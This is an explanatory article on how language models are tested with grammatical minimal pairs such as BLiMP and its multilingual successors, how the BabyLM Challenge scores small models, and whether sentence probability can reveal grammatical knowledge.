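# Testing what language models learn with grammatical minimal pairs, world-knowledge suites and human reading times

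## How a model's probabilities become test scores

Language model researchers have borrowed two tools from psycholinguistics, the study of how people understand and produce language. The first is the controlled sentence set, in which sentences differ in only one way, so any difference in the response is probably due to that change. BLiMP is such a set for English grammar, and EWoK covers basic knowledge of the physical and social world. The second tool is a record of how long people take to read each word of a text.

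To apply either tool to a language model, a researcher needs the probability the model gives to a word or a whole sentence. Much of the disagreement about what these tests measure comes from how the model produces that probability and what researchers compare it with.

### From tokens to a sentence score

A language model assigns probabilities to text, which a separate program, the tokenizer, first splits into units called tokens. A common word is usually one token, and a rare word may take several. A causal model, such as OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019, uses the tokens so far to give every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training repeatedly makes small adjustments to the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next in the training text.

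The probability of a whole sentence then follows from the chain rule of probability, where the vertical bar means "given":

P(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

A product of many small probabilities soon becomes too small for a computer to represent accurately, so researchers take logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. The log-probability of a sentence is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. It is negative because the logarithm of a number below one is negative, and a value closer to zero means a more probable sentence.

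Here is the sum for "The dogs bark." and its ungrammatical twin "The dogs barks.", with invented probabilities and natural logarithms:

| Token | Probability | Log-probability | Token | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.05 | −3.0 | The | 0.05 | −3.0 |
| dogs | 0.002 | −6.2 | dogs | 0.002 | −6.2 |
| bark | 0.01 | −4.6 | barks | 0.0005 | −7.6 |
| . | 0.2 | −1.6 | . | 0.2 | −1.6 |
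| Sentence | 1 in 5 million | −15.4 | Sentence | 1 in 100 million | −18.4 |

The model assigns the grammatical sentence twenty times the probability of the ungrammatical one. The difference between their natural log probabilities is 3.0, and all of it comes from the verb.

A sentence's total log probability is a poor measure of grammaticality on its own, because rare words lower it and each additional token adds another negative number. The grammatical sentence "The dogs bark at the postman." would probably score below the ungrammatical "The dogs barks." The tests therefore use minimal pairs, which are two sentences that differ in one controlled respect, usually with one grammatical and the other not. Because length and vocabulary are nearly constant within a pair, the difference between the two scores is more informative than either score alone.

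The surprisal of a word is its negative log-probability given the words before it. In the example, "bark" has a surprisal of 4.6 and "barks" has 7.6, or 6.6 and 11.0 bits with base-2 logarithms. If a word spans several tokens, its surprisal is the sum of the tokens' surprisals. Studies of reading use surprisal because reading times are also measured word by word.

### Models that fill in blanks

A masked model, of which Google's BERT is the best known, learns to fill in hidden words from the context on both sides, so it does not supply the left-to-right probabilities that the chain rule needs. Salazar, Liang and colleagues proposed a substitute in *Masked Language Model Scoring* (2019). Their method hides each token in turn, leaving the others visible, and records the log-probability that the model gives to the true token. The sum of these values is the pseudo-log-likelihood. Scoring "The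 dogs bark." takes four copies of the sentence, each with a different token hidden.

A masked model's score is called a "pseudo" likelihood because a sentence's probability does not break down into masked-token probabilities, as *Transparency at the Source* (2023) makes clear. In a language with only two sentences, "Hong Kong" and "San Marino", each used half the time, a perfect causal model gives "Hong" a probability of one half and then "Kong" a probability of one. Each sentence therefore gets one half, and the two add up to one, as probabilities should. A perfect masked model gives "Hong" a probability of one given "Kong", and "Kong" a probability of one given "Hong". Each sentence therefore gets one, and the two add up to two, because the method counts the tie between the words twice.

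So a causal model's −15.4 and a masked model's −15.4 are not on the same scale. Accuracies are safer to compare, since each choice between two sentences uses scores from only one model, but the scoring method can change accuracies too. Kauf and Ivanova (2023), in *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring*, showed that the original method inflates the scores of words that the tokenizer splits. If the tokenizer splits "marmalade" into "marma" and "lade", for example, and only "marma" is hidden, the visible "lade" makes it easy to predict, so a rare word gets too high a score. They fix this by also hiding the pieces of the same word to the right of the target. This worked better than the original method and better than hiding the entire word at once. The choice of method changed results even on BLiMP, where the two sentences of a pair are nearly identical, so some of the gap between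 a causal and a masked model on such a test may come from the scoring.

Surprisal is awkward for masked models too, because it depends only on the left context. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (Meyer, 2026) describes a workaround in the evaluation software of the BabyLM Challenge, a yearly contest in training models on about as many words as a child encounters. The software cuts the text off at the target word and hides that word, so that only the earlier words can inform the prediction. For reading times, it also leaves extra blanks at the end, so that the model is less constrained in how the sentence continues.

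### From two scores to an accuracy

An item counts as right if the grammatical sentence gets the higher score, whether by 0.01 or by 3.0, and as wrong otherwise. Accuracy is the share of items the model gets right. In tests with more than two options, the highest-scoring option counts as the model's answer.

The comparison can cover whole sentences or only the part where they differ. Meyer reports that the 2026 BabyLM software does the latter by default, and that he had to switch this off to compare whole sentences. The two methods give the same gap for "bark" against "barks". But "The dogs bark." and "The dog bark." differ at the noun, while the error appears only at the verb. For a causal model, a score confined to the noun compares only how likely "dogs" and "dog" are after "The", so it doesn't test agreement. A masked model doesn't have this problem, because it also uses the verb to predict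 the noun.

An accuracy needs a reference point, usually the chance level, which is the average score from blind guessing. Chance is 50% with two options and 20% with five, but it is less obvious when questions differ in their number of options. The English part of Global PIQA, a test of everyday physical know-how, has 103 questions with four options and 100 with two, and the two groups count equally. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* that guessing therefore earns 37.5%, so a score near 40% is barely above chance.

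When one answer is more common than the others, random guessing is too low a baseline, because a model can beat it by always giving the most common answer. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, that strategy scores 64.0%. One of Meyer's models scored 64.6% after training on 100 million words, which is 14.6 points above random guessing but only 0.6 points above always giving the more common answer.

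All of these levels are nominal. They assume random guessing or always giving the same answer, but a model that lacks the tested ability may do neither. For example, if it favours shorter options, its score will depend on how often the shorter option is right.

A large commercial assistant would answer if asked which of two sentences is grammatical. A small model, meaning here one trained on about 100 million words or fewer, has learned little more than how to continue text, so its response could be anything. Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026), in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, note that in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from the prompt, has proved hard to instil in models this small.

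Much larger models have the same problem. TII's *NeurIPS 2025 E2LMC* (2026), which describes a competition on evaluating models early in training, plots results for models with 500 million to 3 billion parameters. On MMLU, a large set of exam questions, the standard multiple-choice format produced only noise. A variant that treats the answers as completions of a text gave a clearer signal. Comparing probabilities requires only what the model's training already optimised, and it works without further training on the test's own task. Researchers call evaluation without such training zero-shot.

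### The BabyLM Challenge

BabyLM began in 2023 and reached its fourth edition in 2026, with a workshop at EMNLP, a major conference on language technology. The organisers want to know how a computer can learn language from limited input, and they hope to get cognitive scientists and machine-learning researchers to work on this together. BabyLM (2026) cites Chinchilla, a DeepMind model trained on 1.4 trillion words, over 10,000 for every word that a 13-year-old has heard. Another reason for keeping the models small is that a university can afford to train them.

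Entries to BabyLM's Strict track may train on at most 100 million words, and entries to its Strict-Small track on at most 10 million. The official 100-million-word corpus contains 28.4 million words of child-directed speech. Most of the rest is children's stories, film subtitles, Simple English Wikipedia and recorded conversation. Teams may replace any of the corpus with their own text. The BabyLM (2026) guidelines allow any architecture that can assign log-likelihoods or pseudo-log-likelihoods to text.

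Since 2025 a second limit has applied to total exposure, which counts repeats. A model that goes through a thousand-word article ten times uses a thousand words of its corpus limit and ten thousand of its exposure limit. The exposure limit is 1 billion words for Strict and 100 million for Strict-Small, in most cases ten passes over the corpus. Choshen and colleagues justify it on the grounds that more computation was associated with higher scores in the 2024 challenge, which favours rich laboratories, and that no child hears the same input hundreds of times. They chose not to limit computation itself, so a team may still train a bigger model on the same words.

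If a team uses an auxiliary model, for instance to augment its data, Choshen and colleagues count that model's training data toward the word budget too. Yet they let teams generate their training text in any legal way, including by distilling it from another model. In *Qwenfant*, Edman and Fraser (2026) had a pretrained language model shorten the English corpus and translate it into Dutch and Chinese, then trained their entry on the result, which weakens the comparison with a child.

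The 2026 evaluation for the two English tracks has nine parts. The reference levels below for the first seven come from Meyer:

| Part | What it measures | Reference level |
|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | Grammatical against ungrammatical sentences | 50 |
| BLiMP Supplement | Further contrasts, including question answering and reference | 50 |
| EWoK | Whether context changes which statement is plausible | 50 |
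| COMPS | Whether properties carry over to new concepts | 50 |
| Entity Tracking | Where things are after a series of moves | 20 |
| Global PIQA | Everyday physical actions and uses | 37.5 |
| (Super)GLUE | Seven language-understanding tasks, after extra training on each | 57.7 (commonest answer) |
| Reading | How much surprisal improves the prediction of reading times | 0 |
| Age of acquisition | Whether words come in the order in which children learn them | 0 |

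The first six are zero-shot. The organisers kept Global PIQA hidden until shortly before the deadline so that nobody could tune a model to it. For the age-of-acquisition score, teams must submit checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at set points in training. The software tracks each word's surprisal across the checkpoints and correlates the resulting learning order with children's. It returns zero if fewer than three words yield a usable estimate or if the correlation's p-value is above 0.1, so a model that has learned some words can still score zero.

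The overall score is the unweighted mean of all nine, so it averages accuracies together with a correlation and a gain in explained variance. The reference levels matter a great deal at this scale because, among the models Meyer compared at 10 million words, only BLiMP and its supplement gave results reliably above chance.

The multilingual track, new in 2026, allows 100 million words in total across English, Dutch and Chinese, in any mixture. The limit is adjusted by a "byte premium" because the languages take up different amounts of space, so 105 megabytes of Dutch count as 100 of English. Researchers can use the track to study how learning transfers between languages, since Dutch is close to English and shares its script, while Chinese is distant from both. *Language Exposure Matters* (Hwang, Edman and Fraser, 2026) lists BLiMP, Global PIQA and several commonsense tests among the zero-shot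 tasks, and reading comprehension, inference and topic classification among those that involve extra training. Average scores depend heavily on which tasks are included. Edman and Fraser report 38.9 for the official baseline without the hidden tasks and 45.9 with them.

Rooryck, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Feeding BabyLMs Macaroni*, trained eight models in each of eight conditions for this track. Average scores on the grammatical pairs ranged from about 66% to 90%, depending on the language and the test. But the averages were only between 47% and 51% on Winogrande and XStoryCloze, two commonsense tests with two options each.

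Global PIQA's English averages of 37.3 to 38.5 may be close to chance, although they are about 13 points above the listed chance level of 25. If the multilingual track uses the same mixture of two-option and four-option questions as the English tracks, the correct chance level is 37.5.

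## How BLiMP is built and what models score on it

Early minimal-pair tests of neural language models covered a single rule of English, subject-verb agreement. In 2016 Tal Linzen, Emmanuel Dupoux and Yoav Goldberg took sentences from Wikipedia, switched the verb between singular and plural, and checked which form a model gave the higher probability, such as "eats" or "eat" after "The cat". The hard cases contain an attractor, a noun of the opposite number between the subject and its verb, like "cabinet" in "The keys to the cabinet are". Editing real text works for agreement but for little else. In 2018 Rebecca Marvin and Linzen generated sentences from templates, which let them also test reflexive pronouns and words like "ever". They compared the probabilities of whole sentences instead of single verbs. Their vocabulary had fewer than 200 items.

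*BLiMP*, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019), extended the template method to most of the topics that recur in syntax textbooks and fit the minimal-pair format. It has 67 paradigms, each a set of 1,000 pairs testing the same contrast, grouped into 12 broader phenomena.

### Making the pairs

Linguists wrote a template for each paradigm, and a script filled the templates with words. A pair for subject-verb agreement comes about roughly like this:

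1. The template fixes the order of the phrases and the point where the two sentences differ, here the ending of the verb.
2. The script draws a verb from a vocabulary of over 3,000 items, say "disgust". Each item carries grammatical and semantic labels, which record, for instance, that this verb takes an object and that the object must be able to feel disgust.
3. The script draws a subject and an object that fit those labels, such as "these casseroles" and "Kayla".
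4. It writes out "These casseroles disgust Kayla." and "These casseroles disgusts Kayla."

BLiMP mostly omits ellipsis, because both sentences in a pair must contain the same number of vocabulary items and leaving words out changes the length. It also omits errors such as "breaked", because some models don't have that word in their vocabulary. The script produces some odd sentences, such as "Sam ran around some glaciers", but both sentences in a pair are equally odd, so this shouldn't favour either.

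Agreement is the easiest of the phenomena to explain, since the form of one word has to match another. Binding concerns what a pronoun can refer to. In "Carlos said that Lori helped him", the pronoun can mean Carlos. Replace it with "himself" and the sentence fails, because a reflexive needs its antecedent in the same clause, where the only candidate is Lori. (BLiMP relies on stereotyped links between names and gender here.)

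Negative polarity items are words such as "ever" and "any", which need a licensor, for example a negation, a question or "only". "Those banks had not ever lied" is grammatical, but "Those banks had really ever lied" is not. The negative polarity item must also be within the licensor's scope. "Only those doctors who Karla respects ever conceal many snakes" is grammatical, but "Those doctors who only Karla respects ever conceal many snakes" is not, because "only" is inside the relative clause and its scope doesn't include "ever".

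Islands are phrases that a question word cannot be moved out of. English usually moves the question word to the front of the sentence and leaves a gap where it would otherwise go, so "Who will Elizabeth and Gregory cure?" has a gap after "cure". "Who will Elizabeth cure and Gregory?" is ungrammatical because "who" has been moved out of the phrase "who and Gregory", which is an island.

### Two human scores

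To check the labels, Warstadt and colleagues paid people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to choose the more acceptable sentence in each pair. Twenty people each judged the same five pairs from every paradigm, for a total of 6,700 judgments of 335 pairs. Individual judgments matched BLiMP's label 88.6% of the time, and the majority vote matched it on 96.4% of the pairs. A paradigm stayed in the benchmark only if the majority agreed with at least four of its five labels. Two other paradigms failed this test and were left out.

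A model that scores 86% is less than three points below the first figure but more than ten below the second.

The individual figure includes slips by people who earned 25 cents for five judgments. Majority voting removes slips as long as they are scattered. If each person independently had an 88.6% chance of choosing the labelled sentence on every pair, a majority of twenty would choose it practically every time. The majority actually chose it on about 323 of 335 pairs. Carelessness can't easily explain the remaining dozen or so, which may involve dialect differences, sentences that are hard to parse, or bad labels.

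The majority-vote figure of 96.4% is a fairer ceiling for language models than 88.6%, which describes one crowd worker on one attempt, because a model doesn't get bored and its probabilities draw on the writing of a great many people. Passing 88.6% therefore wouldn't mean that a model knew English grammar better than English speakers do. The higher figure is uncertain by about two points either way because it rests on only 335 pairs, and it is slightly inflated because the same votes decided which paradigms stayed in.

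Human agreement also varies between paradigms. One type of island pair contrasts "Who have many women's touring Spain embarrassed" with "Who have many women's touring embarrassed Spain". People chose the intended sentence only 61% of the time, so a low model score on these pairs is weak evidence that the model lacks grammatical knowledge.

### The first results

Warstadt and colleagues tested four models. The simplest was a 5-gram model, which predicts each word from the four before it using counts from 3.1 billion tokens of news. The LSTM, an older kind of neural network that reads one word at a time, was trained on 83 million tokens of Wikipedia. Transformer-XL, an early transformer, was trained on 103 million tokens of Wikipedia and scored 69.6%, level with the LSTM. The 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 was trained on perhaps 8 billion tokens of web pages.

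| Phenomenon (paradigms) | Example of the contrast | 5-gram | LSTM | GPT-2 | One person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anaphor agreement (2) | girls insulted themselves / herself | 47.9 | 91.7 | 99.6 | 97.5 |
| Argument structure (9) | disturbing Mark / boasting Mark | 71.9 | 73.2 | 78.3 | 90.0 |
| Binding (7) | Lori helped him / himself | 64.4 | 73.5 | 80.1 | 87.3 |
| Control and raising (5) | there was bound / unable to be | 68.5 | 67.0 | 80.5 | 83.9 |
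| Determiner-noun agreement (8) | that chair / chairs | 70.0 | 85.4 | 93.3 | 92.2 |
| Ellipsis (2) | which words can be left out | 36.9 | 67.6 | 86.6 | 85.0 |
| Filler-gap (7) | question words and their gaps | 60.2 | 73.9 | 81.3 | 86.9 |
| Irregular forms (2) | broke / broken the unicycle | 79.5 | 89.1 | 84.1 | 97.0 |
| Island effects (8) | phrases that block movement | 57.2 | 46.6 | 70.6 | 84.9 |
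| Negative polarity items (7) | where "ever" can occur | 45.5 | 51.7 | 78.9 | 88.1 |
| Quantifiers (4) | no boy knew fewer than / at most six | 53.5 | 64.5 | 71.3 | 86.6 |
| Subject-verb agreement (6) | casseroles disgust / disgusts | 60.3 | 80.1 | 89.0 | 90.9 |
| **All pairs** | | **61.2** | **69.8** | **81.5** | **88.6** |

The 5-gram model beat chance overall, so some pairs can be solved with local word statistics alone. The neural models did best on agreement, where GPT-2 scored as well as individual people. Islands were the hardest for them, and the LSTM and Transformer-XL scored no better than chance there.

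These averages hide large differences between paradigms. Two of the filler-gap paradigms test whether a model rejects a question word without a matching gap, as in "who many organizations have alarmed Chad". GPT-2 scored 97% on the short version and 94% on the long one. Two others test the reverse error, a gap with no question word, as in "that most men sound like". GPT-2 scored 56% on both, while people scored 77% and 75%. Warstadt and colleagues point out that a model that had learned how question words and gaps go together should reject both errors.

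One polarity paradigm compares the grammatical "Should Monica ever grin?" with the ungrammatical "Monica should ever grin." The LSTM chose correctly 2% of the time, and the 5-gram model and Transformer-XL 1%. Guessing would give about 50%, so these three models consistently gave the ungrammatical sentence a higher probability, presumably because statements far outnumber questions in encyclopedias and news. GPT-2 scored 67% and people 98%.

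An intervening attractor still lowered accuracy on agreement, by 22 points for GPT-2, 20 for the LSTM and only 5 for Transformer-XL.

Scoring whole sentences could distort such comparisons. "The cats are numerous" might get a higher probability than "The cats is numerous" only because "are numerous" is a more common phrase, whatever the subject. So the team also scored just the critical word, on the paradigms that allow it. The two methods gave broadly similar averages, but Transformer-XL did much worse on agreement and binding with whole sentences, because the irrelevant words at the end often reversed which version had the higher probability.

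More parameters didn't seem to help. In a separate comparison, four sizes of GPT-2, from 117 million to 1.56 billion parameters, all scored about 84%, a little above the 81.5% in the main results. More training text did help, but accuracy on the hard phenomena rose very slowly. Warstadt and colleagues retrained the LSTM and Transformer-XL on samples of different sizes and extended the trend lines. If those trends held, both models would need well over 10²⁰ tokens to match people on islands and polarity items.

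That projection has turned out to be a poor guide to language models in general. GPT-2, trained on 8 billion tokens, was already far off the projected line. Five models with 8 to 70 billion parameters score between 97% and 99.5% on the 212 English pairs in *BLiMPPI* (2026), a newer benchmark devoted to polarity items, and nobody has trained a model on anything close to 10²⁰ tokens.

### Where scores stand now

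Large models have little lead over the best small ones on BLiMP as a whole. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) compared the challenge's entries with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and found that some entries trained on 100 million words performed comparably on BLiMP. These small models were well behind on GLUE's language-understanding tasks. BLiMP is therefore now more useful for comparing small models with each other than for ranking frontier models.

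The best-known small model is GPT-BERT, which won both text tracks of the 2024 BabyLM Challenge. Charpentier and Samuel (2024) report in *GPT or BERT* that it scored 81.2% on BLiMP after training on 10 million words and 86.1% after 100 million. The 100-million-word model beat GPT-2's original score with roughly a hundredth of the training text. Comparisons between years of the challenge are slightly inexact because its filter for BLiMP's pairs has changed.

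Later scores are lower because of the exposure limit of about ten passes, in force since 2025. The 100-million-word GPT-BERT of 2024 processed around 31 billion tokens, which works out at something like 200 passes. When the organisers retrained GPT-BERT within the limit, its scores dropped by 7 to 10 points:

| Model | Limit on passes | 10M words | 100M words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-BERT, 2024 | No | 81.2 | 86.1 |
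| GPT-BERT baseline, mostly causal | Yes | 71.7 | 79.3 |
| AMLM hard decay, masked | Yes | 71.4 | – |
| GPT-2 baseline, causal | Yes | 65.2 | – |
| Looped GPT-BERT | Yes | 71.2 | – |
| RecursiveGPT, causal | Yes | 72.2 | 80.7 |

The AMLM result comes from *Mask and You Shall Receive* (2025), whose model changes the mix of tokens it hides during training according to which ones it already predicts well. *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026) reports the GPT-2 baseline from the July 2026 leaderboard, as well as a model with only 12 million parameters that scores almost as high as the GPT-BERT baseline. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (Gülbahar, Edman and Fraser, 2026) reports the highest scores among models trained within the limit. Its model passes the text through the same block of parameters many times, which adds computation without adding parameters that could overfit.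 A May 2026 leaderboard snapshot closely matches these scores, with a best English score of 80.75% at about 100 million words.

The scores to beat are roughly 72% and 81% under the current rules, and 81% and 86% without the limit on passes. Differences of half a point among models trained under that limit may be due only to the random seed.

### Why masked models have tended to lead

The winners of the BabyLM text tracks in 2023 and 2024 were all masked models or hybrids trained mainly on masked prediction. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) concludes that combining masked and next-token prediction clearly beats either alone.

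GPT-BERT is useful for finding the reason because it can run as either a masked or a causal model. Charpentier and Samuel shifted its masked predictions by one position so that each output predicts the next token, as in a causal model, which lets one set of parameters learn both tasks. They trained versions with different mixtures of the two tasks and scored each version with and without the words to the right. Every version except the purely causal one scored better when it could see both sides. Using masked prediction for one sixteenth of the training raised the two-sided BLiMP score by 4.2 points. They suggest that seeing both sides helps because a network restricted to the left context can express less.

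The scoring method may also contribute, because pseudo-log-likelihood counts the dependency between two words twice. In "These casseroles disgusts Kayla", the mismatch lowers a causal model's score only at the verb. It lowers a masked model's score both at "disgusts", given "casseroles", and at "casseroles", given "disgusts". Counting the error twice could help it outweigh irrelevant differences between the sentences, though this is a conjecture.

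The scoring method can't explain all of the difference between models, however. In *BLiMP-RO*, Popa, Feroiu and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 and GPT-BERT on the same Romanian text and scored both from left to right. GPT-BERT was still ahead by 4 to 7 points in all five conditions. The two models also differ in architecture, so masked training may not account for the whole gap.

Masked models have mostly lost their lead under the limit on passes. At 10 million words, the causal RecursiveGPT and the mostly causal GPT-BERT match or slightly beat AMLM. Masked models probably learn less from each pass because they predict only the 15 to 30% of tokens that are hidden, while causal models predict every token. Over ten passes, a causal model makes ten predictions per token and a masked model makes 1.5 to 3. The 2024 baselines fit this explanation. The organisers trained them for less time than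 the winners, and at 10 million words the masked baseline scored 60.6% and the causal one 69.8%. The advantage of masked models in grammar therefore seems to depend on making many passes over the corpus.

### SyntaxGym, Zorro and the BLiMP Supplement

BLiMP compares two sentences and records which one wins. SyntaxGym, which Jon Gauthier, Jennifer Hu and colleagues released in 2020, is stricter about why. Each item has several versions of a sentence, divided into regions, and the researcher states in advance how surprisal in a given region should differ between versions. For question words and gaps there might be four:

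- I know that the plumber repaired the sink yesterday.
- I know what the plumber repaired the sink yesterday. (ungrammatical)
- I know what the plumber repaired yesterday.
- I know that the plumber repaired yesterday. (ungrammatical)

The first prediction is that "the sink" has higher surprisal after "what" than after "that". The second is that "yesterday", directly after the verb, has higher surprisal after "that" than after "what". An item counts as correct only if every prediction holds, so a model that guesses on two predictions scores about 25%. BLiMP scores these two errors as separate paradigms, so GPT-2 could get 97% on one and 56% on the other and still have a respectable average. Warstadt and colleagues recommend a crossed design like this one for a full assessment of islands.

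Philip Huebner and colleagues built Zorro in 2021 to test BabyBERTa, a small model trained on speech to children. Such a model may never have seen "unicycle" or "casseroles", so it could fail a BLiMP pair because of an unfamiliar noun even if it has learned the rule. Zorro uses similar templates but fills them with words that are common in speech to children. Vocabulary also affected results on BLiMP itself, where the LSTM did 5.2 points worse on nouns with irregular plurals, mainly because words such as "alumni" and "theses" were outside its vocabulary.

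The BLiMP Supplement goes beyond single sentences to test meaning and discourse. Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025) introduced it for the first challenge in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*. Its five paradigms include one that checks whether an answer fits its question, so that a "who" question gets a person, and one that checks the word order of yes/no questions. Models score well below their results on BLiMP itself. GPT-BERT got 69.4% and 76.8% at the two corpus sizes in 2024, and its baseline under the limit got 63.2% and 70.4%. Gülbahar and colleagues give the Supplement less weight in their comparisons because it appears noisier.

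### Other languages

Translating BLiMP doesn't work well. In *Right Tool, Right Job*, Wasserman and Beauchemin (2026) trained a model on 92 million words of French and tested it on French translations of the English pairs. It scored 76.3% on the translated BLiMP and 34.0% on the translated Supplement. They attribute the Supplement score, which is far below chance, to the word frequencies that translation happened to produce. The same model scored 86.0% on QFrBLiMP, a set of 1,761 pairs written for Quebec French.

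The Quebec set comes from an official guide to correct usage, and some of its "errors" are everyday words. It counts the verb "matcher" as wrong, for example, because the language office prefers "correspondre". A model can therefore lose points for giving a higher probability to the word people actually use.

MultiBLiMP builds pairs automatically for 101 languages from treebanks, which are collections of sentences annotated for grammar. *BabyBabelLM* (Jumelet, Fourtassi and colleagues, 2025) uses it because no other minimal-pair set covers so many languages. It tests only agreement with the subject in number, person and gender, and a model that does well on agreement may still do poorly on other parts of grammar. Six models that averaged 86.4% on its Icelandic pairs averaged 66.7% on the polarity items in *BLiMPPI*, although the second average comes from only 47 pairs. In English the gap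 was under one point.

BLiMP-RO, a Romanian benchmark, shows the same gap with better human evidence. It covers 50 phenomena with 493 handwritten pairs, plus 5,942 that Claude Opus 5.5 helped to generate and people then checked. Two multilingual models scored 94% and 96% on MultiBLiMP's Romanian pairs but only 82% on the handwritten ones. Popa and colleagues had between 50 and 56 native speakers judge each handwritten pair. On the 488 pairs where one sentence was meant to be ungrammatical, individual choices matched the label 96% of the time, and the majority choice matched it on 487.

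That individual figure is more than seven points above BLiMP's 88.6%. The Romanian participants were mostly university students, the sentences were short and written by hand, and the team left out 20 items with flaws or inconsistent labels. Even so, the gap suggests that using crowd workers and machine-generated sentences lowered BLiMP's figure considerably, which is another reason not to treat that figure as the limit of what an English speaker knows.

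Most sets have been checked less thoroughly than BLiMP. ZhoBLiMP, the Chinese version, has five judgments on each of five pairs per paradigm, a quarter as many as BLiMP. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) gives a reason not to use a large language model for the checking, even though it would be cheaper. Across English, Dutch and Quebec French data, three commercial models caught few of the pairs that people reject. The pairs they did flag tended to be ones that other language models get wrong, so deleting those pairs would raise scores while leaving most of the doubtful labels in place. The human judgments for Quebec French were themselves not very consistent, with a split-half reliability of only 0.45.

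*TatBLiMP* (Saetov and Gaynullin, 2026) contains 1,248 pairs covering 16 phenomena in Tatar, a Turkic language with about five million speakers. A native speaker approved each pair, but no one has run a separate study of human judgments. Two models trained only on Tatar, with 125 and 478 million parameters, scored about 97%. Multilingual models with 31 to 120 billion parameters scored between 80% and 92%. Correcting for sentence length widened the Tatar-only models' lead.

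The Tatar benchmark's paper acknowledges its limitations. Its list of phenomena came from English by way of Turkish, and its "island" pairs actually test the position of a question word in a participial clause. It also leaves out vowel harmony, one of the first things a Tatar speaker notices. The vowels of a suffix have to match those of the stem, so "books" is "kitaplar" and never "kitaplär". Vowel harmony is missing because an error produces a word that doesn't exist, and the construction rules allow only real words. The same rule excludes very little from BLiMP, since English has almost no grammar of this kind.

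## Whether sentence probability can reveal grammatical knowledge

Minimal-pair tests treat probability as evidence of grammaticality, but linguists warned against confusing the two long before neural language models existed. In *Syntactic Structures* (1957), Noam Chomsky gave the example "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". This sentence and the same words in reverse order were both extremely improbable when he made it up, yet English speakers accept only the first as grammatical. Chomsky predicted that if someone ranked all word sequences of a given length by their statistical resemblance to English, grammatical and ungrammatical ones would appear throughout the list.

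Mistakes can be probable too. Katzir (2026), in *Linguistics, LLMs, and the inference to the best explanation*, sorts examples by both properties:

| Example | Follows the rules? | Probable? |
|---|---|---|
| Kim danced | Yes | Yes |
| The lettuce the cabbage saw absconded | Yes | No |
| The key to the cabinets were missing | No | Yes |
| The a dog saw | No | No |

The lettuce sentence is silly but grammatical. It means that the cabbage saw the lettuce and the lettuce ran off. The sentence about the key is ungrammatical, but people often produce sentences like it because the plural "cabinets" comes just before the verb.

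Katzir argues that the distinction between correct and probable is fundamental to people, in art and moral judgment as well as in language, while language models output only probabilities. He also distinguishes competence, which is a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, which is how the speaker uses it on a given occasion. Someone who writes "The key to the cabinets were missing" knows the agreement rule and will often correct the verb on rereading. Katzir sees no such gap in language models, so he counts their errors as failures of competence.

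### The demand for a threshold

People can tell that "The dogs barks" is wrong without comparing it to another sentence, but minimal-pair tests don't require this of a model. Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024) object in *Reply to Hu et al* that evaluating people and models by different standards overestimates the models. They argue that if a model needs a comparison that people don't, that is itself a difference between the two.

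They also propose testing whether some probability threshold has most grammatical sentences above it and most ungrammatical ones below, as should happen if probability reflects grammaticality. In results from two GPT-3 models, the best possible threshold sorted only 60% and 58% of the sentences correctly. They then repeated the search for 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Accuracy ranged from 55% to 61%, on BLiMP's sentences as well as the original ones.

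Leivada and colleagues further argue in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) that an experiment with only grammatical errors can't show that surprisal is specific to grammar. Similarly, if people taste dishes that differ only in whether they contain too much salt, their facial expressions will track the salt, but it doesn't follow that every grimace at dinner means too much salt. Surprisal may also rise when a sentence has an odd meaning or doesn't suit the situation.

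### Why matched pairs can work without a threshold

In *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) accept that probability does a poor job of separating grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. They argue that this follows from how text is produced, so it isn't evidence that a model has failed to learn grammar.

In their framework, a writer starts with a message and puts it into words, usually correctly and now and then with an error. The probability of a string s adds up all the ways it could have come about:

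P(s) = Σ P(m) × P(g | m) × P(s | m, g)

The sum runs over every message m and both values of g, which is 1 when the writer follows the grammar and 0 when the writer makes an error. The argument then rests on these premises:

1. Every message has exactly one grammatical wording, and every grammatical sentence has exactly one message.
2. Writers rarely make errors, and the probability of an error, ε, is about the same for every message.
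3. An error produces a string close to the intended one. At each step there are K possible errors, so any particular error has a probability of about ε/K, and each further error multiplies the probability by ε/K again.
4. The strings under test are not surrounded by sentences with vastly more probable messages.

A grammatical sentence then gets nearly all its probability from writers who meant it and got it right. That is P(m) × (1 − ε), or roughly P(m). An ungrammatical string has no message of its own, so its probability comes from writers who meant a neighbouring sentence and slipped. That is about P(m′) × ε/K, where m′ is the neighbour's message. Dividing the first by the second and taking logarithms gives:

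log P(grammatical) − log P(ungrammatical) ≈ log P(m) − log P(m′) + log(K/ε)

In a well-matched pair, the ungrammatical sentence is a failed attempt at the grammatical one, so both have the same message. The message terms cancel, leaving a gap of log(K/ε), which is always positive because ε is below 1 and K is at least 1. If ε is 0.01 and K is 100, this particular error occurs about once for every 10,000 correct versions, and the gap is log(10,000), or about 9.2 nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

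When two sentences are unrelated, their message terms don't cancel. If the grammatical sentence's message is 100,000 times rarer, the message terms contribute −11.5 nats and the total is −2.3. The ungrammatical sentence is then ten times as probable as the grammatical one, even though the model has the error rate exactly right. Differences of this size are common. In the barking dogs example, each token lowers a sentence's log probability by just under 4 nats on average, so three extra tokens would lower it by more than the error does.

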